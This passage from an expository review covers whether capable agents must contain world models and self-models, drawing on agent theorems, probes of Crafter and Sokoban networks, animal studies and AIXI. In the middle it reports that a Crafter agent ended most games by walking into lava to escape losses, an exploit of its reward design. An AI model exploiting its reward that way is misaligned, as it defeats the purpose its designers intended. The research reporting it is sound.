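The best possible robot switches at k = 7. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The true probability is 0.7.

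A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because switching one value of k earlier or later would lower its chance of success too much. At k = 6, for example, turning left would give it a 0.35 chance of success, but it needs at least 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

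The general limit on the error is

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Each attempt adds two subgoals (get to the door and push it, then obtain the right result), and the first move adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error at a depth of 11, which allows five attempts, is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. At a depth of 101, which allows fifty, it is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent with a δ of 0.9 needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet at a depth of 901 its error is also at most about 0.07.

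Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.015. This is larger than P, so the agent could behave as if a one-in-a-hundred event never happened and still satisfy the theorem.

#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then inferred the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error for some of the conditions.

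| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The error fell with more training and deeper goals. Deeper goals helped very little for agents trained for 500 steps, presumably because these agents contained little accurate information to recover. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's requirement of a limited failure rate on every goal. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate on long goals was low.

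But these agents were planners that each built an explicit model from training data and used it to choose actions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, even when the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't test whether a learner without an explicit model would develop an implicit one.

### Goals that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction that matters just as much for simple agents. Even if an agent is perfect at every immediate goal, meaning every goal it must achieve with its next action, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

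Suppose a panel has two buttons and the agent's goal is to have a lamp on at the next step. The agent presses the left button, which is the best choice whether the left button works 90 per cent of the time and the right one 80 per cent, or the left works 2 per cent of the time and the right 1 per cent. If the buttons do the same thing, either choice is best, however often the lamp comes on. The proof relies on this last case, because any choices the agent makes are compatible with an environment in which all actions have the same effect, and in that environment the probability of any given outcome could be anything from 0 to 1.

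The agent still has some information, because its choice implies that the left button is at least as good as the right one. A ranking of actions is enough for an agent that only ever needs the best next action, but it isn't enough to predict what any of those actions will do.

This agent can handle every immediate goal, so having a wide range of goals does not by itself require a world model. Being able to reach distant places does not require one either, if the agent has unlimited time. In the kind of environment that Richens and colleagues describe, an agent that tries each of its actions in turn whenever it returns to a state will eventually reach every state. It would therefore be perfect at every goal of the form "eventually reach this state", with no information about where any action leads. These goals have a depth of 1, where the main theorem gives no useful limit. A real animal would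 starve while it worked through its options. Such a deadline would make knowledge of the surroundings more useful, but the theorem does not include one.

#### One fixed reward

The theorem also assumes that someone can give the agent one goal after another, but many reward learners have a single, fixed reward. The rat in the T-shaped maze, for example, learns to find food, and nobody can give it the separate goal of betting on how often a door will open.

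Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much the best policy for one reward implies about the environment. They start from complete ignorance, with all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. An environment with three states and two actions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. By symmetry, each is the best policy in an eighth of the possible environments. Learning which one is best therefore rules out seven eighths of the possibilities, which amounts to 3 bits of information. In general,

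information = number of states × log₂(number of actions)

The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent discounts later reward or averages reward over time.

By this measure, even the caretaker's policy is informative. Someone who knows that always shutting the door is best can infer three facts, one for each kind of weather. But a policy provides little information compared with a full model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy provides about 46 bits. A full model has 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about a fortieth of a bit per probability. An agent with one fixed reward can thus behave perfectly while containing only a small part of a world model.

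### Random choices and hidden facts

The 2025 theorem covers agents that never choose at random and can see everything relevant about their state. Two 2026 papers remove these restrictions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices but requires δ to be below a half. The stiff door shows why a condition like this is needed. A robot that chooses left or right by tossing a coin, then carries out its choice as well as possible, succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate can't exceed 1, so the robot's δ on these goals is at most 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the door.

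Below that threshold, the agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities, but less precisely. With a P of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and fifty attempts, Cifuentes's limit on the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that it holds even if the agent is good at far fewer goals.

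Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the better side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m, the worse side wins otherwise, and the agent backs the worse side in a proportion w of cases. Then

failure rate = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side wins 80 per cent of the time, m is 0.3. An agent that backs the wrong side one time in five then has a failure rate of 0.2 × 1.2/1.6 = 0.15. If the better side wins only 51 per cent of the time, the same error rate gives a failure rate of less than 0.01. A low average failure rate therefore means that the agent usually gets the clear cases right, but the agent may know almost nothing about bets that are close to even.

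When the agent can't see everything, bets at even odds show only whether it puts an event's probability above or below one half. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 60 per cent lottery but not to a 70 per cent one, its estimate must lie between those two figures. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

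The information that an observer can recover in this way covers what will happen if the agent does something, but not what would have happened if it had done something else. Suppose a rat can press one of two levers on each trial, and each lever works half the time. The rat presses the left lever and gets a pellet. The levers might always work on the same trials, in which case the right lever would have worked too, or always on different trials, in which case it wouldn't have. The transition probabilities are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

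#### Keeping track of the season

An agent with a partial view sometimes needs memory. A rat that passed a coloured sign at the foot of a maze has to keep some trace of the colour if it needs that information at the junction, which looks the same whichever colour the sign was. Nayebi proves more generally that if two histories end with the same view but call for opposite bets, each with a clear answer, an agent whose memory is the same after both must often get at least one of the bets wrong.

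He applies the result to what he calls regimes, which are background conditions that the agent can't see directly. For example, a bird feeding on a beach might find worms on 80 per cent of its visits in spring and 20 per cent in autumn, although the sand looks the same. If the bird's memory doesn't distinguish the seasons, it will bet on worms equally often in both. Its average failure rate on these bets then can't fall below 0.375, however it divides them. To do better, the bird needs a memory that differs between spring and autumn.

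Nayebi compares variables that keep track of a regime to emotions and to bodily signals such as hunger, which last for some time and affect many kinds of behaviour at once. A frightened animal, for example, eats less, looks around more and startles more easily. The comparison concerns only what such a variable does in the agent. Nayebi does not commit to any theory of emotion, claim that the agent feels anything, or make any claim about consciousness.

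Even the comparison of functions goes further than the theorem. The bird's memory has to reflect the season whenever a bet with a clear answer depends on it. A separate record for each beach would meet this requirement, and no single variable would have to influence the bird's attention, learning and behaviour elsewhere. The records also wouldn't need to be about the bird itself.

### How much the goals assume

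Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, and the stiff door example shows why. The robot never needs to open the door ten times for any further purpose. Its goal is to commit in advance to a statement about how often the door will open, and it succeeds if the statement is true. The robot needs no model to get back to the door between pushes, since it could try its actions in turn until it arrived. All the knowledge that the proof extracts comes from the robot's first move.

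It is partly fair to say that the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove, since an agent that reliably wins bets about transition probabilities obviously has information about them. But the proof makes this idea precise by giving a limit on the error that depends on the failure rate and the length of the goals. An agent competent at every goal up to a certain depth would also have to win these bets, because they are among those goals. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would be enough too, and the narrower set that Cifuentes uses is a step in that direction.

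The theorem is hard to apply to actual animals and programs. People would call an agent broadly competent if it could find food, build a shelter and get home in the dark, even if it failed at most either-or goals of depth 101. Nayebi accepts this, and points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. How much of a world model an agent must contain therefore depends on what it has to do.

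Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced goals of this kind when a first mistake could kill them. An animal that must choose correctly between two courses of action without a trial run needs to know which is more likely to succeed. Dennett gave his Popperian creatures this same advantage. If animals did face such goals, simple navigation could have led to world models, and through them to abilities that other theories attribute to social life or scarce food. The theorem supports this account only for animals that faced enough different multi-step choices of this sort. If the same dangerous choice came up in every generation, natural selection could have built in the right response without a model.

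That possibility also affects the conclusion that a general agent must have *learned* a world model. The proof is about the information in a policy, so it would apply equally to a policy the agent inherited or a programmer wrote.

### Containing a model and using one

Suppose a huge table listed the right action for every possible combination of goal and history in the world of the stiff door, like Block's conversation machine but with actions in place of replies. A robot that looked up its actions in the table would satisfy every assumption of the 2025 theorem. An observer could give the robot either-or goals, find the switching point and conclude that the door opens about 65 per cent of the time.

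The robot's table contains a world model in the sense used here, because the effects of actions can be worked out from it. But the robot never works them out, and it doesn't predict anything when it acts. A planner has a model and also uses it, because its predictions affect what it does. Richens and colleagues make the same qualification. They prove that a policy encodes a model, but leave open whether the agent plans with it and what the agent can be said to know.

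They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This follows for agents that meet their conditions if "model-free" means that the agent contains no information about the effects of its actions. But the term usually means only that the learning method lacks an explicit model, and a network trained this way might still come to contain a model, and perhaps use it.

Li and colleagues argue that behaviour can't settle whether a network has a model of the world, since a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without being what they would call a model of the game. They propose looking inside the network instead. On their definition, it contains a model if we can recover the relevant facts about the world from its internal activity with a simple calculation. The model counts as learned only if those facts are harder to recover from the raw input, since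 otherwise the network might merely have passed them along.

Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. If a simple calculation on its network's activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains the plan. If that position is also enough to determine how the motors move, the network uses the plan. Such a plan represents only where things are at the moment. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network could meet their conditions and still lack a world model as defined here.

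### Changing what a value learner sees

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a program that played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights creatures and eventually mines a diamond. The program earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls.

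Naderi and colleagues trained the program with a standard model-free actor-critic method. They studied the critic, which learns the values, rather than the actor, which picks the actions. They edited the critic's input, for example by removing a diamond from view, and recorded how its value estimate changed. The main tests used the program after 10 billion training steps.

A diamond is only useful to a player with an iron pickaxe. If the critic had only learned to associate diamonds with reward, it should have given a higher value to any scene with a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 scenes from just before the program first mined a diamond and made four versions of each, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent expected from random ranking.

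Other rules produced similar results. The critic assigned the highest value to having iron together with a stone pickaxe in 87.7 per cent of 6,567 cases, and a higher value to a ripe plant than an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of 1,883. Nearby water usually raised the value most when the player was both thirsty and in poor health. The critic's values met all the conditions of this rule in 82.3 per cent of cases, and all those of the equivalent rule for food in 83.2 per cent.

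The critic also seemed to use the player's possessions to estimate how much reward was left. In 89.1 per cent of 10,000 games, giving the player its possessions from late in the game lowered the critic's value for both an early scene and a late one. This makes sense because each achievement brings a reward only once, and a player with many tools has probably completed most of them. The shortage of remaining rewards also helps explain why the program ended 69 per cent of its games by walking into lava. Lava ended the game without a penalty, whereas playing on risked losing health for little gain. When Naderi and colleagues trained another copy with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements.

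The critic clearly responds to combinations, such as a diamond with the right pickaxe, and not only to single objects. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the critic contains an implicit world model. A learner of cached values can do the same if it treats "diamond with pickaxe" and "diamond without pickaxe" as different situations, just as a rat might store separate values for a lever when it is hungry and when it is thirsty. The critic produces one number for each scene, and a high number doesn't indicate that the diamond will be in the player's inventory if the player swings the pickaxe.

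The method also limits the conclusion. The diamond test used only moments when the player was facing a diamond and about to mine it, so it didn't test whether the critic could take account of a diamond several steps away. Editing the input shows that the input affects the value, but not how the critic computes the value from it. The main results come from a single training run. Even if the critic contains a world model, the actor might not use it, because the critic's role is to guide the actor's training.

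### Finding a plan inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in a network's internal activity. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

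The agent had learned from 250 million moves with a model-free method. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this design solved more puzzles when they had extra time to compute, which could result from planning or from complicated rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

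Bush and colleagues began with probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. One set of probes was trained to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again later in the game and from which direction. Another set was trained to predict whether the agent would later push a box off the square and which way. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

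A probe can succeed because the network's activity contains the information or because the probe itself has learned to solve the puzzle, a general problem that Richens and colleagues raise. Here, the probes were too simple to solve much of the puzzle themselves. The smallest had only 160 adjustable numbers and read the activity for one square at a time. Similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the information about future moves was much easier to find in the network than in its input.

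When Bush and colleagues combined the probes' outputs for all the squares, the predicted moves usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, although some had a step missing. The paths changed as the network computed. In one puzzle, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The agent extended some paths forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at the same time. This resembles a known search method that works from both ends, and is evidence that the agent was evaluating its plans and not just storing them.

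Finding a plan with a probe doesn't show that the agent uses it, because the network might contain a record of its plan that has no effect on its moves. So Bush and colleagues directly changed the network's activity to represent a different plan, and found that they could steer the agent into carrying it out. They also found that the plans appeared during training around the time extra computation began to help.

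Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning. An agent will respond sensibly to a change in its internal model only if it already has a model of causes and effects, so assuming that it responds sensibly also assumes that it has such a model. The objection is weaker here because the response was a result of the experiment, and the agent could have ignored the new plan or moved at random.

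The Sokoban study gives much better evidence than the Crafter study that an agent uses what its network represents. The probes found information in the network that they couldn't easily get from the board, the agent showed signs of revising its plans, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered those plans. The study doesn't show that the network could predict the result of every action in every position, which a complete model of Sokoban would require. The plans cover what this agent is likely to do, and its model may not cover much more than that.

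None of the theorems explains why this agent learned to plan. It had one fixed goal, and it could make permanent mistakes, which the 2025 theorem assumes cannot happen. A more likely reason is that it kept meeting new puzzles in which a bad push was permanent, so neither a stored solution nor trial and error would have been enough. The network's design probably helped too. It kept separate activity for each square of the board and ran three rounds of computation before every move, which suits a search for paths. A network without these features might have solved fewer puzzles, or solved them in some other way.

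## What a self-model is and which tasks require one

The network that learned to play Sokoban contained information about the squares its player would step on next. This information concerns the agent's future behaviour, but a self-model also has to represent that behaviour as the agent's own. The philosopher John Perry described the difference in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and he eventually found that the sack was in his own trolley. He had known that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realised he was that shopper.

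Perry could report his discovery, but with animals and programs, researchers have to look for a similar effect on behaviour, such as the agent using the information to adjust its own senses, movements or choices. Some very simple mechanisms meet this standard, so it helps to divide self-models into five grades, from an internal copy of a movement command to the idea of oneself as a lasting individual.

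### Telling one's own noise from other noise

A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. Its ears are on its front legs, and the song reaches 100 decibels near the animal. Yet crickets can respond to outside sounds while they sing, as *A History of Corollary Discharge* notes. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket* (2003), Poulet and Hedwig recorded from two neurons that carry sound information to the brain. They removed one wing from some crickets, so that they made the singing movements silently, and played them artificial song. One of the neurons fired at about 337 spikes a second when the artificial song played between silent chirps, and at about 97 when it played during one.

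Responses also dropped when the researchers disconnected the nervous system from the wings, so that no movement took place. The reduction therefore came from the network that issues the commands to sing. Biologists call an internal copy of a motor command a corollary discharge. Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced this one to a single identified type of neuron. It protects the cricket's hearing, because loud song would otherwise leave the auditory pathway less responsive to quieter sounds for a while.

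When a cricket sings, its wings also produce enough wind to set off the escape response in a resting cricket, which detects approaching predators with wind-sensitive hairs at its rear. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that one of the neurons that trigger escape responded 40 to 95 per cent less to a puff of air that coincided with the commands to sing. Singing crickets are not startled by their own wind, though outside wind can still silence them or make them flee.

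A learner of cached values that senses only moving air has a single value for running away from it. If that value is high, the learner interrupts its own song at every chirp, and if it is low, the learner ignores predators. One extra input, whether it is singing now, lets it store a separate value for each case. The task therefore requires very little information about the self. The cricket's solution is also crude. It depends on when a sound arrives, not where it came from, so during a chirp the cricket treats a rival's song the same way as its own.

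### Knowing one's own body

An agent with a model of its body can predict what a movement would do before making it. Changing the body is one way to test for such a model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, it began with random movements, recorded how its body tilted, and formed several self-models that could explain the result. It then made the movement for which the models' predictions differed most.

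Suppose one model has a complete left leg and another is missing the lower half of that leg. If both predict a tilt of 10 degrees when the robot lifts its right leg, that movement won't help decide between them. But if they predict tilts of 5 and 25 degrees when it pushes with its left leg, a single push should rule one out. The robot used the best model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it used the same procedure to form a new self-model and find a limp that suited its damaged body.

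An agent that learns cached values can also recover from an injury, if it has enough time. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots would have tried hundreds of thousands of movements, and that a planetary rover doing this might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. So an agent without a body model fails when trials are scarce or dangerous.

Even then, the agent may not have to diagnose the damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could walk again within about two minutes of an injury, without finding out what had broken. It had a stored map of thousands of ways of walking and how well each should work with an intact body, and it tried promising ones until one worked well enough. The map came from a simulation of the robot, so much of the search for ways of walking had been done in advance using a body model. But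 the robot never corrected that model to account for the damage.

It is harder to establish whether an ordinary reward learner develops a self-model without a designer's help. In *Probing for consciousness in machines* (2025), Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues used a model-free method to train agents to find the stairs in a room of 15 by 15 squares. In one experiment, the agent had a memory but saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. The researchers trained probes, like those in the Sokoban study, to read the agent's position from its memory. They excluded squares near the walls, where the view would have revealed the position. This left 11 rows and 11 columns, so a blind guess at the row or the column would be right 9.1 per cent of the time. The probes were right 25 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the room and the type of probe.

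The memory evidently contained some information about where the agent was. The comparison with blind guessing may overstate the probes' success, though, because the agent's row is easier to guess if it spends more time in some rows than in others. The agent's position is also as much a fact about the room as about the agent. Immertreu and colleagues leave it to later work to separate the self-model from the world model, and to test whether changing the stored position would change what the agent does.

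Nachkov (2024), in *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction*, instead built a self-model into SubjectZero, a program that plays the video game Pong. SubjectZero stores a list of numbers for each of the two paddles and one for the ball. It learned to locate all three on the screen by comparing its guesses with their true positions in the game's memory. It combines the list for its own paddle with a signal that depends on whether the ball has got past either player. As it plans, it can follow its own paddle through imagined future moves.

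Nachkov tested the program only on Pong and reports no comparison with a version that lacks the self-model. Earlier programs had learned to play Pong well without one, so the game doesn't require it. The designer also decided in advance which paddle was the program's own, so the program, unlike Perry in the supermarket, didn't have to identify itself.

### Hunger and pain

Hunger can drive an animal's behaviour without the animal using it as information. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Terry Davidson tested whether rats could use hunger as a signal. Some rats received mild shocks in a chamber only on days when they had gone without food, and others only on days when they had eaten. The rats learned to freeze in whichever condition had come before shocks, so they could use their own hunger much as they would use a tone that predicted shocks.

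An agent that learns cached values passes this test if hunger is one of its inputs. Without that input, it can still find food, but it can't learn to press one lever when it is hungry and another when it is thirsty. The harder task is to act now on a need the agent will have later. In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept western scrub-jays, which store food, in two compartments on alternate mornings and gave them breakfast in only one. When the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store nuts one evening, they put more of them in the compartment without breakfast.

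The jays had never stored food there before, so past reward for storing it can't explain the choice. They might have foreseen a hungry morning. Or the compartment might have reminded them of hunger, and hunger might make jays store food. A second experiment weakens this last explanation. Each compartment now provided a different food for breakfast, and the jays stored each food where they didn't usually get it. But a tendency to spread different foods around would also produce that result, so neither experiment shows conclusively that the birds represented tomorrow's hunger as their own.

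Artificial agents can also receive information about an internal state. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave a model-free learner a number that they call its belief that it is in pain. The learner moved around a 7-by-7 grid and earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent on the food. They subtracted a multiple of the pain belief from the reward it learned from.

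The belief comes from a small statistical model with two hidden states, pain and no pain. At each step the model receives a signal that the learner's last outcome was either "noxious" or "harmless". In the version for normal pain, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.8 if the agent is in pain and 0.1 if it isn't. If the belief before the signal is 0.22, Bayes' rule raises it to

(0.22 × 0.8) / (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.1) = 0.69

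and a harmless signal would instead have lowered it to about 0.06.

Petrowski and Gašić compared learners in a world where the food kept moving to a new corner. Apart from any deduction for pain, the learners earned reward only from the food. The best learner without the pain belief spent about 1,587 of its 5,000 steps on the food. With the normal pain model, the figure rose to 3,102, and with the chronic pain model it rose to 4,143. In the chronic pain model, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the signal carries no information and the belief stays near 0.78 whatever happens. Petrowski and Gašić attribute such gains to self-awareness, but the chronic pain result makes this doubtful.

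A constant deduction can help for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. If food is worth 0.7 and the deduction is also about 0.7, staying on the food brings 0 and every other square brings −0.7. When the food moves away, the value of the old corner quickly falls below that of actions the learner has not tried lately, so the learner searches elsewhere. The advantage also depends on the reward's other terms. Pain raised the score by less than 1 per cent, or not at all, in a world where the food stayed put and the reward already compared each outcome with a target level.

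### Knowing what one knows

Psychologists test whether animals have information about their own knowledge by letting them decline a test. Suppose a rat hears a noise and has to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. A correct answer earns 4 pellets and a wrong one earns nothing. Before answering, the rat can decline the test and take 3 pellets instead. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 4p pellets on average, so it should decline whenever p is below 0.75.

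| What the rat does | Easy noise (p = 0.95) | Hard noise (p = 0.55) | Average if half the noises are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every test | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Declines every test | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Declines only the hard ones | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

In a similar experiment in 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal found that some rats declined more often when the noise's length was close to the boundary between short and long. These rats may have registered that they were unsure, but a learner of cached values would make the same choices. If a four-second noise is close to the boundary, and taking the test after it has earned 2.2 pellets on average while declining has earned 3, the learner will decline. It does so because of what followed such noises in the past, and needs no information about its own knowledge.

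To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a situation with the same external cues whether or not the animal knows the answer. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and later offered them a test of picking it out from four. Before the four pictures appeared, the monkeys chose whether to take the test, so they couldn't use those pictures to judge its difficulty. On some trials they had to take it.

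Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise. It will get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70 per cent of the compulsory tests right. If its decisions to decline are unrelated to its memory, it will also get 70 per cent on the tests it chooses. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will get 100 per cent. Hampton's two monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones. They also declined more often when he had shown them no picture to remember.

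Other controls target the history of reward directly. An experimenter can switch to a new task, in which no stimulus has a history, and see whether the animal declines the hard trials from the beginning. The experimenter can also withhold feedback until the end of a block of trials, so the animal can't easily connect a failure with a particular stimulus. Monkeys have done well in versions of both. The second control may be weaker than it looks, because Mike Le Pelley showed in 2012 that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce one set of results with delayed feedback.

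An animal that passes every control may still be using cached values. A faint memory is an internal state, and the animal could learn that declining the test brings more reward when its memory is faint, just as it could learn to decline after a four-second noise. Learning from reward would then explain the choice, and the animal would also have information about its own memory. A learner fails Hampton's test if its inputs don't include the state of its memory. The opt-out test doesn't show whether a monkey also represents itself as a creature that forgets.

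### Being the same individual later

Someone who writes a shopping list treats the person who will read it tomorrow as herself. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested for an early form of this ability in 1996. They secretly put a sticker on a child's head while filming a game, then played the film back a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up for the sticker. The youngest children did not, although children usually recognise themselves in a mirror by the age of two. (They may have had trouble with the idea of a recording rather than with the idea of a past self.)

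An agent that learns cached values can give up a reward now for a larger one much later. Temporal-difference learning passes value back step by step from later states to earlier ones, without representing who will receive the reward. Such an agent fails when information about it identifies it only by description. If it hears that whoever borrowed the red bicycle in May must return it today, it needs to know that it was the borrower to comply.

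People can lose much of this ability and remain intelligent by most standards. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian patient known as K.C. could not recall any event from his life or say what he might do the next day. Endel Tulving, who studied him for years, reported that his intelligence and language were largely normal and that he could still play chess. His case is good evidence against the claim that intelligence requires memories of one's own past. But he still knew facts about himself, such as where he lived, so he is not an example of intelligence without any lasting self-model.

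### What the world-model theorems leave out

The theorems about competent agents and world models do not settle how much self-knowledge such agents need. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the chance that a given action leads from one state to another. If the state includes a robot's battery charge or knee angle, the recovered model covers the body as part of the environment. It does not cover the robot's policy, which the procedure takes as input. Such a model might predict that taking the stairs with a low battery usually ends in a fall, but not that the robot tends to take the stairs. Adding bets about the agent's next action wouldn't help, since the agent could win them by betting on "left" and then going left.

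The theorem assumes that the agent can always return to any state, so it also doesn't apply to a robot that permanently loses a leg. Nayebi's result about hidden conditions, such as the season, would also apply to a shortage of salt in the animal's body, but the result doesn't require the agent to represent that shortage as its own.

### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

If intelligence requires a self-model, the best possible reward learner ought to have one. Marcus Hutter defined a candidate for that title, called AIXI, in 2000. It considers every computer program that could be its environment, keeps those that would have produced everything it has observed so far, and scores each plan by

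value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward that q returns for the plan)

Here q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and the sum covers all the programs that remain. Suppose only two remain, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits. The first returns a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second returns 0 for left and 3 for right. Left is then worth 1/8 and right is worth 3/32, so AIXI goes left, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

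No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and some never finish. By definition, it earns the highest expected reward over this weighted set of computable environments, so it would get the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The weights depend on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs can contain AIXI itself, because AIXI is not computable.

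AIXI can still learn about a body. If a wheel comes loose, programs in which "turn left" no longer works will fit its observations best. AIXI has trouble when something can damage the hardware that computes its choices. Suppose a robot running AIXI has ten steps left. At a panel, a light shows which of two buttons will earn a reward of 1. The safe road to the panel takes four steps and leaves time for six presses. The short road takes one step and leaves time for nine, but it passes a magnet that scrambles the robot's processor, making it press buttons at random.

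| Road | What AIXI calculates | What the robot would earn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 |
| Short | 9 | 4.5 |

AIXI takes the short road because its calculation assumes it will take the best available action at every later step. Experience might not correct this mistake. Suppose an engineer repairs the robot afterwards and leaves its records intact. The records show wrong presses followed by no reward, which is exactly what AIXI would have predicted for those presses. AIXI treats its past actions as inputs to the environment and never as evidence about what it will do next.

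Another problem is that AIXI never observes its own destruction. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter pointed out that some programs in the sum stop producing output, and that their weight can be read as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. Death then counts as a reward of 0 from then on. If each of the next ten steps would bring 0.5, living is worth 5 and AIXI avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 while death stays at 0, so AIXI seeks death, although such a subtraction wouldn't normally change which action is best. Martin, Everitt and Hutter also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls the longer it survives.

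On Legg and Hutter's definition, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires a model of one's own decision-making. But the definition counts only environments that can't alter the agent's internal workings, so it doesn't measure whether an agent knows that a magnet could damage it. No animal lives in such an environment, because the parts of an animal that make its decisions can be injured.

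An embedded agent is one that is part of the world it acts on. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition for such agents in which the environment runs the agent's program and can alter it. The best agent is the program that would lead to the best results if someone installed it. By this standard, a program that takes the short road scores 4.5, so taking the safe road is better. The definition determines which program to install, but not how that program could reason about itself.

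Elliot Catt and colleagues addressed part of that problem in 2023 with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions from its past ones and uses those predictions to estimate future reward. They proved that, under certain conditions, it comes to perform as well as AIXI. Such an agent could in principle learn from its wrong presses after passing the magnet to expect more of them. But because it still exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment, it could learn this without representing the processor that the magnet had scrambled.

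## Whether learning from reward can happen without awareness

The equations for temporal-difference learning and AIXI don't refer to conscious experience, but brains might still need it to carry out this kind of learning. Most research on the question has studied people, because they can report what they noticed.

"Without awareness" can mean several things. A person may not see the cue that predicts a reward, or may see it without noticing what it predicts. In both cases the person is awake and conscious, and is usually aware of the reward. A person in deep sleep or an insect without a head may have no experience at all. Results about hidden cues therefore don't directly show whether a creature with no experiences could learn.

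### How to tell whether someone was aware

To show that people can learn without awareness, an experimenter has to hide something, show that people learned about it anyway, and check that it stayed hidden. One way to hide a symbol is masking, in which it appears for about a thirtieth of a second with a busy pattern before and after it, and most people see only the patterns. Experimenters can also leave the cue in plain view but give people a second task, so that they miss the connection between the cue and what follows.

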